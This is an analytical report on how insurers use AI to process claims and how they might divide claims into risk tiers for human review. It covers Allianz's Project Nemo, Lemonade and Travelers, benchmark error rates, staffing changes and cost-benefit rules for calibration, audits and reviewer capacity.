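# Human Review of AI-Processed Insurance Claims: Risk Tiers, Staffing and Cost

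## What happens to a claim when AI does part of the work?

An insurance claim is a request for payment after a loss that a policy may cover. The insurer has to establish what happened, whether the policy covers the loss and how much is owed, and then pay or refuse. People did this work for most of the industry's history. Insurers now use artificial intelligence (AI) to read the documents, check them against the policy, estimate the loss, look for signs of fraud, propose a decision and, in some lines of business, make the payment.

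Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' financial strength, told US state regulators in August 2026 that the most consistent reply he hears from insurers to questions about governance is that a human is in the loop. His remark appears in the minutes in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US states coordinate insurance regulation. A reviewer here means anyone who checks an AI's output on a claim (an adjuster, nurse, doctor or auditor). The reply leaves open at which points between the first report of a loss and the last appeal a reviewer checks the claim, and whether they have an hour or twenty seconds for each file.

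### A fridge full of spoiled food

Home contents policies in Australia typically cover food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes how the German insurer handles such claims, up to AUD 500, with Project Nemo, a system it launched in Australia in July 2025. Nemo consists of seven AI agents, which are programs that each do one task. The article gives the example of an imagined customer, Laura in Adelaide, who lost AUD 250 of food in a 20-hour outage.

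Laura files the claim online, which begins the intake stage. A planner agent starts the workflow and a cyber agent monitors data security. An online form needs little interpretation, but other claims arrive as invoices, phone calls or doctors' letters. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers and found insurers using generative AI to extract data from invoices, audio recordings and medical reports. A person can also take the call or check the extracted fields against the original. Human involvement is useful at this stage because every later step will use any wrong date or amount recorded here.

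Next, one agent verifies that Laura's policy pays for food spoilage in severe weather, and another confirms that a weather event matches the claim. If the claim were for a damaged roof, software would examine photographs at this stage, and an adjuster could look at the same photographs or visit the house. Another agent then checks for signs of fraud. *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023) reports that US home insurers mostly use fraud models to refer claims for further investigation. A false alarm therefore delays an honest claim even if the insurer eventually pays it.

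A payout agent calculates the amount. An audit agent then reviews the process, summarizes the other agents' decisions and passes the summary to a claims professional, who decides on payment. The summary reaches the professional less than five minutes after Laura files. Allianz puts the whole processing time at a day or a few hours, down from several days, which suggests that most of the remaining time is spent waiting, probably for the professional. The insurer then pays or refuses the claim. If it refuses, Laura can appeal, and a person reviews the file again.

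How much the claims professional protects her depends on whether that person opens the policy and the weather record or reads only the summary. A test of AI models on whole claims gives some idea of what a reviewer who reads only the summary could miss. For *InsClaimBench* (2026), researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities built 3,780 synthetic motor, property and health claims from real claim materials and rules, with known right answers at each level. They ran six AI models on the claims and gave four claims experts a sample of about a tenth of the case families.

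| Judgment | Six AI models, share right | Claims experts, share right |
|---|---|---|
| A single rule | 87.1–95.5% | 94.0% |
| Every rule in the case | 14.7–36.9% | 92.5% |
| Contract and claimant eligible | 78.7–92.6% | 93.5% |
| What happened, and why | 70.2–75.6% | 97.6% |
| Coverage and exclusions | 83.6–92.2% | 95.1% |
| Pay or refuse | 74.2–80.2% | 96.8% |
| Pay or refuse, with the right amount | 47.5–73.2% | 96.3% (amount alone) |

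The gap between the first two rows is mostly arithmetic. An average case involved about 23 rules. A model that gets each one right 95.5% of the time, with errors falling independently, would get all 23 right in roughly 35% of cases, and the best model managed 36.9%. (The experts' figures in those rows are harder to explain: they can both hold only if nearly all the experts' mistakes fell in a few cases. Their score on paying or refusing is the safer comparison.)

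In 48% to 67% of cases, the model reached the right decision but got at least one rule wrong. A reviewer who checks only whether the decision looks sensible has no reason to question such a file. But the same faulty reasoning could lead to a wrong decision on the next claim, where the facts may differ. When the researchers changed a fact so that one of the three intermediate judgments should change, models that had judged the original case correctly got the altered one wrong 29% to 40% of the time.

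Two things limit how far this applies to Laura. First, the claims in *InsClaimBench* are synthetic, text-only and much harder than spoiled-food claims. Second, the models answered most levels in separate requests, each with the full file, so an early mistake could not affect a later answer except when a model calculated the amount from its own decision to pay. In a working system that hands results from one agent to the next, an early mistake can affect every later step. For this reason, some commenters on an earlier draft of a regulators' questionnaire, NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), wanted insurers to test the whole process and not just each model.

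### A request for treatment

Prior authorisation is a health insurer's decision, made before treatment, on whether it will pay. The steps are much the same as for a claim, starting with a doctor's office sending a request with medical records. Software can check whether the treatment needs authorisation, whether the records are complete, and whether they meet the insurer's clinical criteria. The request is then approved or goes to a nurse or doctor.

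*2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) covered 93 US health insurers. For individual policies, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to approve requests, and nine to deny them. Because these counts combine live systems with plans, they don't show how many insurers already use AI to deny treatment. Still, the gap suggests that insurers are far more willing to use AI in decisions to approve requests than in decisions to deny them.

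If the insurer wrongly refuses Laura's claim, she is AUD 250 short until someone corrects the mistake, and a late payment repairs most of the damage. A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses a scan or an operation may put it off, pay for it privately or go without. An appeal that succeeds two months later can't make up for the lost time. In both cases, a wrong approval costs the insurer money and the claimant nothing. The same error rate can therefore be tolerable for claims like Laura's and alarming for medical ones, and a late check helps the patient much less than it helps Laura.

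### Automation, augmentation and support

The draft supplement to US regulators' examination handbooks, which NAIC published with the August minutes, sorts AI systems into three levels by how much they leave to a person. Automation involves no human intervention. In augmentation, the system suggests an answer or gives advice to a person who is making a decision. In support, it supplies information without suggesting a decision or action.

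Nemo as a whole is augmentation, because the agents recommend and a person decides, although the coverage, weather and fraud checks within it run in sequence without human review. The same insurer's German pet business is largely automation. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, software extracts the text of an uploaded invoice, AI models check fields such as the date and policy number against policy data, and cases where the system is uncertain go to human experts. The rest are processed fully automatically, and made up 49.7% of claims in 2025. The industry calls this straight-through processing, which means deciding and paying a claim without a person looking at it first.

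An Allianz executive calls the human in the loop "a core principle across all our AI applications" and adds that payout decisions are never automated under Nemo. These statements and the pet figures can both be true only if "in the loop" includes much less checking than Nemo involves. For pet claims, a person sees the doubtful half and is otherwise available on request.

The draft treats support as the least harmful use of AI and counts only models that augment or automate decisions about consumers as having a direct consumer impact. In practice, support is hard to separate from augmentation. A fraud score of 92 out of 100 is formally just information, but it would make almost any adjuster suspicious of the claim. An adjuster who reads an AI summary instead of a 60-page file will miss whatever the summary left out. According to NAIC's minutes, Imsirovic gave claim summaries as an example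 of output that calls for meaningful review, by which he meant review by someone with enough knowledge of the case, enough time and the authority to overturn the result.

Imsirovic also separated three kinds of AI. Predictive AI scores, ranks, classifies or flags, as a fraud model does. Generative AI produces new content, such as a summary of a claim file, which can be worded confidently even when it is wrong. Agentic AI takes a series of steps towards a goal, uses tools and can change things in other systems, so one error may cause others before a person can step in. A single system can contain all three. The kind of AI does not determine the stakes, which are higher for a predictive model that decides who gets surgery than for an agent that updates addresses.

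### Where the reviewer can stand

Nemo uses review before the decision, meaning that a person checks every claim before the insurer pays or refuses it. This can catch wrong payments and wrong refusals while they are still easy to fix. It is poor at catching errors that look reasonable individually. If a model undervalues every roof by 8%, each estimate may pass, and nobody working file by file will see the pattern. Reviewing every claim also takes the most labour, which tempts insurers to shorten each review. In the German pet system, people review only the cases that the software flags as uncertain. This saves most of the work but misses mistakes in unflagged cases, and inaccurate output is the risk that insurers in the EIOPA survey cited most often for generative AI.

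An insurer can instead require human review only before an adverse decision, one that refuses, cuts or ends a payment or treatment. The health insurers' preference for AI approvals is consistent with this approach. For patients, this check matters most because it comes before the harm. However, nobody reviews approvals, so every wrong payment the AI approves goes through, including successful frauds. The check can also miss underpayments and delays. If the AI values an AUD 400 loss at AUD 250 and pays that amount, the system records an approval. A claim that sits for weeks waiting for one more document may never count as adverse either.

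In an audit, a reviewer rechecks claims after they have been decided. The insurer picks them at random, whatever their risk score. A hypothetical insurer handles 2,000 claims a working day, pays 1,400 of them automatically and audits 2% of those payments. If 3% of the automatic payments are wrong, it makes 42 errors a day. The auditors check 28 files a day and on most days see at most one of those errors, so the audit gives any particular claimant almost no protection. But over 20 working days they check 560 files and, if they notice every error, find about 17, which is enough to estimate the true error rate at between about 1.5% and 4.5%. An audit sample is the only one of the four kinds of review that measures mistakes nobody suspected. It can reveal the undervalued roofs if someone adds up the results, but it comes too late for a patient who has already gone without treatment.

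The last route to review is appeal, where the claimant selects the case. The reviewer gets a specific complaint, often with new evidence, which makes the error easier to find. But overpaid claimants do not appeal, and neither do people who do not know that the insurer relied on a wrong fact. Fewer than 10% of the home insurers in Gaffney's survey told customers more than the law required about which data they used and why. Humphreys found that 44% of health insurers let consumers challenge or correct the data behind prior authorisation beyond what credit-reporting law requires, and 42% did so for claims. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that the decisions were right.

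Insurers can combine these. A cautious insurer would review every claim before the decision and keep audits and appeals as a backstop, but the volume of claims makes this expensive. Ten minutes is not long to read a claim, open the policy and check the AI's reasoning against both. Yet for the invented insurer, spending ten minutes on each of 2,000 claims takes 333 hours of work every day. If a reviewer has six productive hours a day and costs $400 a day, that requires 56 people and about $22,000 a day. At one minute per claim, six people could do the 33 hours of work, but in a minute a reviewer can do little more than read the AI's summary and agree with it.

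## How much have insurers handed to AI, and what has happened to their claims staff?

Some insurers no longer have a person look at every claim. Lemonade, a US company that sells home, renters, car and pet insurance mostly through chatbots, automates a little over half of its claims. Allianz automated about half of its German pet claims in 2025. Travelers, a large US insurer of homes, cars and businesses, probably automates about a third. All these figures come from the companies, and they don't measure how often the automatic decisions were right.

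AI's effect on claims jobs is less clear. Travelers has cut its claims call centres by a third, while State Farm plans to hire thousands more claims staff.

### Taking the report

In January 2026, Travelers introduced an AI voice agent for customers who phone in a claim, according to Carrier Management (2026). OpenAI (2026), which supplies the models behind the company's AI Claim Assistant, says the assistant takes reports of damage to cars, answers questions about the policy, collects the details and submits the claim. Travelers started in eight states and went countrywide within two months. Of the customers who use the assistant, 85% to 90% finish filing their claim with it. This figure comes from the supplier and excludes customers who never used the assistant. It covers only the filing of claims, which still need a decision afterwards.

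The assistant's answers to policy questions may matter more than the completion rate. If it wrongly tells a caller that the policy doesn't cover the damage, the caller may hang up without filing a claim. That leaves no refusal for anyone to review or for the caller to appeal. Travelers could estimate how often this happens by having someone listen to a sample of calls from the 10% to 15% of callers who don't finish.

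Lemonade relies on AI even more at this stage. Its claims chatbot, AI Jim, takes 96% of first reports without human help, according to the company's annual report for 2025.

### Proposing and making decisions

Project Nemo, the Australian system for spoiled-food claims, goes further because its agents recommend whether to pay and how much before a claims professional decides. About 95% of these claims fall within its AUD 500 limit. In a later account, Allianz adds that possible rejections go to experienced claims handlers, that employees learn to challenge the AI's recommendations, and that managers' dashboards compare the AI's output with the outcome of each claim.

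The dashboards are a good idea, but if the professionals approve nearly everything the AI recommends, the outcomes will match the recommendations and the dashboards will show excellent results, whether or not the recommendations were right. To avoid this, Allianz would need some outcomes that don't depend on the AI, for example from reviewers who decide a sample of claims before seeing its recommendations.

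Allianz also has a tool called Insurance Copilot for its claims handlers. It searches documents, flags things a handler might miss and recommends a course of action. The handler verifies the information and makes the final decision. Allianz presents the tool partly as a way to avoid overpaying. That is a legitimate aim, but if a tool mostly flags reasons to pay less, careful reviewers will mostly make corrections that favour the insurer, so they need equally good warnings about underpayment.

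At the end of 2025, Lemonade automated roughly 55% of its claims from start to finish, processing them instantly or almost instantly. If AI Jim, its claims software, has no authority to settle a claim or the claim raises concerns, it assigns a human expert based on specialty, qualifications, workload and schedule. The expert opens the file in a system that suggests next steps, warns of suspicious activity and, where possible, already contains a decision on coverage. In the regulators' terms from the previous section, slightly over half of Lemonade's claims count as automation and many of the rest as augmentation. Lemonade lists overpayment of claims by its algorithms as a business risk.

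Travelers' chief executive, Alan Schnitzer, told analysts in January 2026 that more than half of all claims were eligible for straight-through processing and that customers chose it about two-thirds of the time. Multiplying the two gives at least a third of claims, or around 500,000 of the 1.5 million that Travelers handled in 2025, assuming the company uses the term in its usual sense. It processes another 15% with what Schnitzer called advanced digital tools, a phrase that doesn't specify how much of the work a person does.

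These percentages overstate automation's share of the money paid, because a cracked windscreen counts as much as a burnt-down warehouse. Travelers paid out more than $23 billion in 2025, an average of about $15,000 per claim, and that total includes serious business losses. Insurers begin by automating small, simple claims, so the automated share of the money is probably much smaller than a third.

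It also isn't clear that Lemonade is more willing than Travelers to trust software. Lemonade sells a lot of pet and renters insurance, where claims are often small and come with an invoice. Allianz's different rules for Australian food claims and German pet claims show how much depends on the product.

Allstate, another large US insurer, has mostly announced plans. Coverager's *Allstate, ALLIE and the beast* lists claims processing among the intended uses of ALLIE, an AI platform the company is building. CIO Dive reported that chief executive Tom Wilson described eight components that would let AI agents deal directly with one another on the earnings call for the second quarter of 2026, but that the company gave no launch date. In November, Wilson said customers could expect a personal AI assistant early in 2027 (Hemenway, 2026, *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant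 for Customers*). Allstate already has an AI agent that answers customers' questions. None of these statements includes the number of claims involved, the savings or who will make the final decision, so they are evidence only of intent.

### What the companies say they saved

Allianz reports that claims take 80% less time to process and settle with Nemo. This is roughly consistent with its other figures of four to seven days before Nemo and a day or less since.

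All of these figures measure how long the customer waits, which can be very different from how long staff work on the claim. Allianz explains that food claims used to take days because its teams were busy with more serious damage from the same storm. If a claim needs 15 minutes of work but spends six days in a queue, removing the queue cuts the total time by almost 100% but might save no labour. Nemo presumably saves some labour, since people no longer look up the weather or the policy, but the 80% figure doesn't show how much.

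Loss adjustment expense is the cost of handling claims, as opposed to paying them. At Lemonade it fell from 13% to 7% of premiums in the three years to the third quarter of 2025, while claims volume grew more than 2.5 times, according to Insurance Business' *Lemonade reports record Q3 growth and path toward profitability*. Many larger insurers report about 9%. In a letter to shareholders, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Lemonade Books Q3 Net Loss of $37.5 Million* (2025), the company said it had turned claims handling into "a near fixed expense". It expects to halve the 7% figure.

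The numbers fit that description. If Lemonade's spending on claims handling had stayed the same, an 86% rise in premiums would have reduced the ratio from 13% to 7%. Handling 2.5 times as many claims for the same money would mean each one cost 60% less to handle. However, the ratio also falls when an insurer raises its prices. If premiums go up by 10% and nothing else changes, 7% becomes 6.4%, with no gain in efficiency.

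Lemonade's cost per pet claim, which fell from $65 to $14, doesn't have this problem, though it would also fall if customers filed more small claims for things like routine check-ups. Still, the 78% drop is large enough that automation probably contributed substantially.

Even large savings on handling are small compared with what insurers pay out in claims. If an insurer spends 7 cents of every premium dollar on handling claims and 60 cents on paying them, halving the handling cost saves 3.5 cents. If less careful handling makes payouts 5% too high, the insurer loses 3 cents, which cancels most of the gain. If it makes payouts 5% too low, the insurer appears to save 6.5 cents, but almost half of that is money owed to customers. An insurer's costs can therefore fall because it handles claims more efficiently or because it underpays them, and only an audit of individual claims can show which.

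Travelers has put no dollar figure on its claims automation. Its general expense ratio fell from 31.5% in 2016 to 28.5% in 2025, but that fall can't be the result of automating claims. Schnitzer explained that savings in the claims organisation appear in loss adjustment expense instead.

### Fewer people on the phones, more on the claims

Schnitzer told the same analysts that Travelers' "claim call center population is down by a third", but did not say since when. He also said the company planned to go from four call centres to two during 2026. When an analyst asked how AI would change the size of the whole workforce, he declined to give a projection and said only that premium per employee had risen and would keep rising.

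Some of the staff who left the call centre may have moved to other jobs in the company. A second Carrier Management (2026) article, from February, describes a company programme to train call centre employees and move them into "more strategic roles". Neither article gives the number who moved, or how many of them now review claims. The call centre cut is also little evidence of a change in review staffing, because call centre staff mainly take reports and answer questions. The number of people who assess damage and decide coverage may not have changed.

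State Farm, by contrast, said in September 2026 it would add about 3,000 people to its claims staff of 30,000 by the end of 2027, according to Insurance Journal's *State Farm to Increase Claims Workforce by 3,000* (2026). It expects to hire about 5,500 in total, which suggests about 2,500 will replace people who leave.

State Farm attributes the new jobs to growth, new vehicle technology, changing repair methods and more severe weather. It also says it will keep combining better technology with human judgment, but it doesn't attribute the jobs to checking AI, so they don't prove that AI creates more work for people. Another possible reason is pressure over slow payments. A companion story to Claims Journal's *State Farm Says It's Adding 3,000 More Jobs in Claims Next Year* (2026), from the start of the same month, covers a lawsuit in which Los Angeles County accuses the insurer of delaying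 and denying fire victims' claims. State Farm did not connect the hiring to the lawsuit.

Adding 3,000 people to State Farm's claims staff does not guarantee more attention for each claim. Its current staff of about 30,000 handles nearly 11 million claims a year, or about 367 per person. With 33,000 people, that would fall to 333 if the number of claims stayed the same, but it would remain at about 367 if claims also grew by 10%, to about 12 million.

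Claims staff now handle an average of about one and a half claims each per working day. At six productive hours a day, that is roughly four hours of staff time per claim, including inspections, phone calls, negotiation and management. An insurer that replaces this work with a ten-minute check of an AI's decision has removed most of the human work on the claim, even though it can still say that a person is involved.

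Lemonade shows a third pattern. If its handling costs really are nearly fixed, the company has handled many more claims without a proportional increase in its claims budget. This can reduce employment without job cuts, because the company hires fewer people than it otherwise would have.

These three cases are compatible, because AI can take over phone calls and small invoices while storms and expensive car repairs create more work for adjusters. The cases can't show which effect is larger across the industry, and weather, prices and market share all affect staffing. But they suggest that the claims left for people will be harder on average. If half of an insurer's claims take 20 minutes and half take three hours, the average is 100 minutes. Once software handles the short ones, the average for the rest is 180 minutes. A manager who keeps the old target for claims per day will then unintentionally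 reduce review, because reviewers will have far too little time for each claim.

Claims adjusters seem unhappy with AI. TechSpot's *Claims adjusters say AI is making the insurance process harder, not easier* (2026) reports an analysis by Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers. Among adjusters' reviews that mentioned AI, 98% were negative, the highest rate of any occupation in the analysis. The true share of unhappy adjusters is surely lower, because people who are satisfied with a tool rarely mention it in a review of their employer. The comparison with other occupations is more informative, since the same bias presumably affects them.

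### What insurers say people are for

A common position is that AI should do tasks and people should make decisions. It appears in the title of Davis (2026), *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions*, and Allianz describes both Nemo and Insurance Copilot this way. The main argument for it is accountability. Sedgwick (2026), a third-party claims administrator, argues that a person in the loop is "not optional" because claims decisions have legal, financial and emotional consequences, and the organisation and its people remain responsible for bad ones.

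Tasks and decisions are hard to separate because they overlap, as support and augmentation do. Software that chooses which documents to read, summarises them and calculates the amount has largely decided the claim.

Lemonade's practice, and Allianz's for German pet claims, instead assumes that simple claims don't need a person at all. Customers get their money sooner, and staff can concentrate on cases that need judgment. A human signature seems to add little to a correct AUD 60 payment. But software often decides which claims count as simple, and it can be wrong about that too. A routine-looking invoice may hide a fraud, or a customer may be entitled to much more than they asked for.

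There is more agreement that AI saves time than on how to use the time saved. Allianz says that automating small claims leaves more capacity for large ones. Sedgwick says more frankly that some organisations will choose higher caseloads while others invest in deeper review. Management makes that choice, because the technology permits both.

Suppose the invented insurer from the previous section gives 160 of its 2,000 daily claims a 45-minute review, which takes 20 people. If an AI summary saves 15 minutes per review, the insurer can either do the work with 14 people and save $2,400 a day, or keep all 20 and have them spend those 15 minutes comparing the summary with the original file.

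The incentives favour the smaller team. The $2,400 saving is certain and appears in the accounts immediately. Deeper review has an equally certain cost, but its benefits are visible only if the insurer measures errors. When a reviewer corrects a wrongful refusal, the insurer also has to pay the claim. Insurers still have good reasons to review more deeply, including the risk of lawsuits, regulatory action and lost customers. But a promise that AI will free staff for more careful work means little without figures for the minutes they spend on each claim before and after AI is introduced.

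### What policyholders want

*Insurers are bullish on AI, but policyholders want a human on standby* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports a study in which people were comfortable using AI for general questions, but trust dropped to 45% for filing a claim. The article's keywords include Hi Marley, which sells messaging software to insurers, so the company probably ran or paid for the study. It has an interest in the finding because its customers are insurers that want to stay in touch with policyholders. The result is plausible, but I would not put much weight on the exact percentage.

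Customers' behaviour looks more favourable to AI than their stated opinions. At Travelers, about two-thirds of customers eligible for automated claim processing choose it, and most people who start filing a claim with the voice assistant finish.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because someone can distrust AI in general and still use it for a dented bumper when the alternative is waiting for a person to call back. Travelers' customers also choose automatic processing before they know the result, and only for claims the company considers suitable. Their choice is good evidence that people like fast payment of small claims, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a refusal no person had checked.

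## How should claims be divided into risk tiers?

A risk tier is a class of claims that all get the same amount of human review. An insurer that can't afford to check every claim needs a principle for sorting them, and the natural one is to compare the cost of a review with the harm it is likely to prevent. A review is worth its cost when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the AI's decision is wrong, *L* is the harm if it is, *d* is the catch rate (the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer notices and corrects) and *c* is the cost of the review.

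If the AI gets 2% of small payments wrong, a mistake does $300 of harm on average, and reviewers catch 70% of mistakes, then a review prevents 0.02 × $300 × 0.7 = $4.20 of harm on average. At $400 for a reviewer's six-hour day, a ten-minute review costs about $11, more than the harm it prevents, so the insurer should pay the claim without one. If the AI gets 5% of proposed refusals of medical treatment wrong, with $8,000 of harm per mistake and the same catch rate, a review prevents $280 of harm on average. That review takes 45 minutes and costs $50, so a person should review the refusal.

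These figures are invented, but the two conclusions don't depend much on them. The small payment would be worth reviewing only if the AI's error rate rose above 5% or the average harm came close to $800. The refusal is worth reviewing unless the AI's error rate is below 0.9%. The estimates matter most for claims that fall between these two.

The catch rate is the least certain number, partly because it depends on how long the reviewer spends. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from search theory in which each extra minute catches the same share of the remaining errors. If 45 minutes catch 70% of wrong refusals, another 45 would catch 70% of the rest, or 91% in total. The second 45 minutes would prevent another $84 of harm and cost another $50, so on these assumptions the refusal should get a longer review. By the same formula, a quick look at the small payment isn't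 worth the cost, since the first minute would prevent about 70 cents of harm and cost $1.11. Real reviewers need that minute to open the file, so the formula probably overstates how much short reviews catch.

The rule also assumes that reviewers never turn a right decision into a wrong one. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, add the expected cost of the reviewer's errors to the cost of the review. They tested this with simulated reviewers on a system that predicts whether a river will be too warm for salmon. Without review, accuracy was 92.7%. Sending the riskier days to reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%, while reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

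Suppose reviewers wrongly overturn 1% of correct refusals, at a cost of $8,000 each. That reduces the $280 benefit by $76, to $204, which is still far more than $50. For small payments that the AI nearly always gets right, reviewers' mistakes could cancel the benefit of review.

### What goes into a tier

An insurer can't measure the harm and the error rate for each claim in advance, so it has to sort claims by features it can observe.

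The claim amount is the easiest feature to use, but it is also easy to use the wrong amount. If the AI values a $4,000 loss at $250, sorting by the AI's figure makes the file look like a small claim. The insurer should therefore sort claims by what the claimant asked for or could be owed, not by what the AI proposes to pay.

An adverse decision belongs in a higher tier because the claimant bears the harm and often can't tell that the decision was wrong. Irreversible harm, such as from a wrongly refused operation, also raises *L*.

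The claimant's vulnerability can matter as much as the amount claimed. After a fire, a delay in paying $2,000 might annoy one family but leave another with nowhere to live. EIOPA's *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) calls for a risk-based and proportionate approach. In its response to the draft, AAE (2025), the European actuaries' association, pointed out that motor and home insurance can affect access to essential services, and that settling such claims "may have life-altering financial consequences" even where the AI does not meet the formal definition of high risk. An insurer that puts health claims in the top tier and all other lines of business below would miss vulnerable motor and home claimants. It also may not know which claimants are vulnerable unless they have a way to tell it.

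Novelty and the AI's confidence are both relevant to *p*. A claim is novel if it differs from those the insurer used to develop and test the system, for example because the policy wording is new or the region has never flooded before.

All of these features depend on what information the insurer receives. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) gives the example of a prior authorisation request for a patient whose most likely diagnoses, gastroesophageal disease and musculoskeletal pain, have a combined probability of 70%. If the request lists every possible diagnosis, the calculated risk is 5.57% and the insurer approves it. If it lists only the benign diagnoses, the insurer denies it, and if it lists only the serious ones, the calculated risk is about 18%. A request that lists only the most likely diagnosis can therefore look low-risk because it omits the serious possibilities.

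It is safer to give each claim the highest tier that any one of its features requires than to combine the features into a single points score. With a points score, high confidence can offset the fact that the decision is a refusal and put the claim in a lower tier.

*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) sets the boundaries by accuracy instead. It ranks AI diagnoses by a reliability score and accepts the largest share that still meets an accuracy target. The AI works through doubtful cases five times, and a clinician reviews those on which the runs disagree. An accuracy target is easy to explain to a board, but it treats a $60 overpayment and a wrongly refused operation as equal mistakes, so it makes sense only within a group of claims with similar stakes.

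### When the confidence score is wrong

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. For example, the AI should be right on 98% of the claims that get a score of 98%.

A score can rank claims correctly by risk and still be poorly calibrated, for example if every estimate is too high. Ranking is enough if the insurer only wants to review the riskiest tenth of its claims. The review rule also needs calibration, because it compares the dollar value of a review with its cost. If the score implies a 2% error rate on a small payment and the true rate is 8%, a review looks worth $4.20 when it is worth $16.80, and the insurer skips a review that would have saved more than it cost.

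The errors in these scores are systematic. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. An insurer that relied on such scores would send reviewers too many easy claims and too few hard ones.

A score can be well calibrated on average and still be much too high for some claims. Suppose the AI is 98% confident about each of the 1,400 claims that the example insurer pays automatically each day. It gets 1% of the 1,330 routine claims wrong, and 20% of the other 70, which fall under a new policy wording. That makes about 13 errors in the first group and 14 in the second, or 2% of all the claims, as the score implies. Reviewing one of the 70 claims would prevent $42 of harm for $11, but nobody reviews them because the score puts them in the lowest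 tier.

Evidence from other fields suggests this worry is realistic. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested AI models on satellite images with disturbances such as cloud and motion blur. On clean images, setting aside the least confident 10% of answers raised average accuracy. This gain shrank to zero as the disturbance grew, and it turned negative for the most overconfident models. When Yu and colleagues moved their salmon system to ten other river stations, it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, but a rule based on its confidence sent only 8% to 36% of days to a reviewer.

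Yu and colleagues also tried a separate novelty check, which measured how far each day's data lay from the training data. It flagged every day at every station, which is safe but doesn't separate higher-risk days from lower-risk ones. An insurer in the same position would have to review every claim of the new kind until it had enough results to recalibrate the score.

A guarantee that holds across all cases can still fail for rare ones, such as fraud. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) studies conformal prediction, a method that gives each case a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one in, say, 90% of cases. If the set contains both "fraud" and "honest", the case goes to a person. Across 15 datasets, one of them with 0.17% fraud, the guarantee held overall, but the set sometimes contained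 the right answer for less than 1% of rare-class cases. Setting a separate guarantee for each class raised the rate for the rare class by an average of 61.7 percentage points. An insurer can apply the same idea without conformal prediction by checking its confidence scores separately for payments, refusals, fraud flags and each new product.

### Why the lowest tier needs an audit

An insurer can do those checks only if it knows which decisions were right. It learns this from reviews, and claims in the lowest tier are not reviewed.

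*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for language models that can pass questions to an expert. The system learns whether an answer was right only when an expert checks it. If early results make answers at some confidence level look more accurate than they are, the system stops sending them to experts and gets no further evidence to correct the mistake. To prevent this, the algorithm assumes the lowest accuracy that the evidence so far allows, so an untested kind of answer goes to an expert first and becomes automatic later. A new type of insurance claim should likewise start in a high tier and move down only once reviews show that the system handles it accurately.

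Starting pessimistically isn't enough, because the algorithm assumes that accuracy at each confidence level stays the same, while policies, repair prices and frauds change. The insurer also needs to keep auditing a sample of the claims it believes are safe. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) recommends random full reviews of this kind, along with checks on which groups of people the system sends to a reviewer.

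Of the 560 payments that the example insurer audits in 20 working days, about 28 would fall under the new wording. If the auditors noticed every error, they would find five or six among those 28 and about the same number among the 532 routine payments. The difference between error rates of one in five and one in a hundred would be easy to see, provided somebody records which wording applied. Moving the 70 claims up a tier would then cost about $780 a day and prevent about $2,900 of harm.

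The Swedish MASAI trial, summarised in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, tested risk tiers in breast cancer screening. It randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms with a risk score of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The AI group needed 44.2% less reading work, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the usual group. This is strong evidence that tiers can save labour without lowering quality. But unlike straight-through claims, which no person reviews, every mammogram in the lower tier still had a human reader.

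The tiers were also less reliable for cancers that were not found at screening. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared an older and a newer version of a mammogram model. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For cancers that came to light between screenings, the share stayed at about 45%, though some of those had probably not been visible yet. An insurer that judged its tiers only by the errors its reviewers had already found would see the first kind of improvement, but would not know what share of the errors they missed had been in the top tier.

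### When there are too few reviewers

The review rule works only if the insurer can always pay for another ten minutes of reviewer time. On the day after a storm it can't, so some reviews that are worth their cost won't happen. The insurer should then rank claims by benefit per minute of review.

Suppose a reviewer has 90 minutes left. Reviewing the refusal from the start of this section takes 45 minutes and prevents $280 of harm, or about $6.20 a minute. Reviewing a mid-sized payment with a 6% error rate and $2,000 at stake takes ten minutes and prevents $84, or $8.40 a minute. For a small claim under the new policy wording, the figure is $4.20 a minute. If the reviewer ranks claims by total benefit, refusals come first, and reviewing two of them prevents $560 of harm. Ranking by benefit per minute would instead lead the reviewer to check nine mid-sized payments in the same time and prevent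 $756.

The ranking puts payments ahead of refusals of treatment, but the order reverses if the harm from a wrongful refusal is valued at more than $10,800, which is a low figure for a patient who goes without an operation. The ranking is only as reliable as the estimate of harm, so there is good reason to require human review of some claims by rule and rank only the rest.

*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) shows that the best policy puts a price on scarce review capacity, whatever the reviewer's wage. At $5 a minute, for instance, reviewing the refusal costs $225 and reviewing the mid-sized payment costs $50. Both reviews are worth the cost, but reviewing the small claim is not. When the backlog clears, the price drops back towards $1.11 a minute and the small claim is reviewed. Saketos and colleagues reach a similar result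 for queues, where the accuracy an answer needs to go out unchecked falls as the backlog grows. This minimises total cost, but makes a claimant's protection depend on how busy the insurer is that week.

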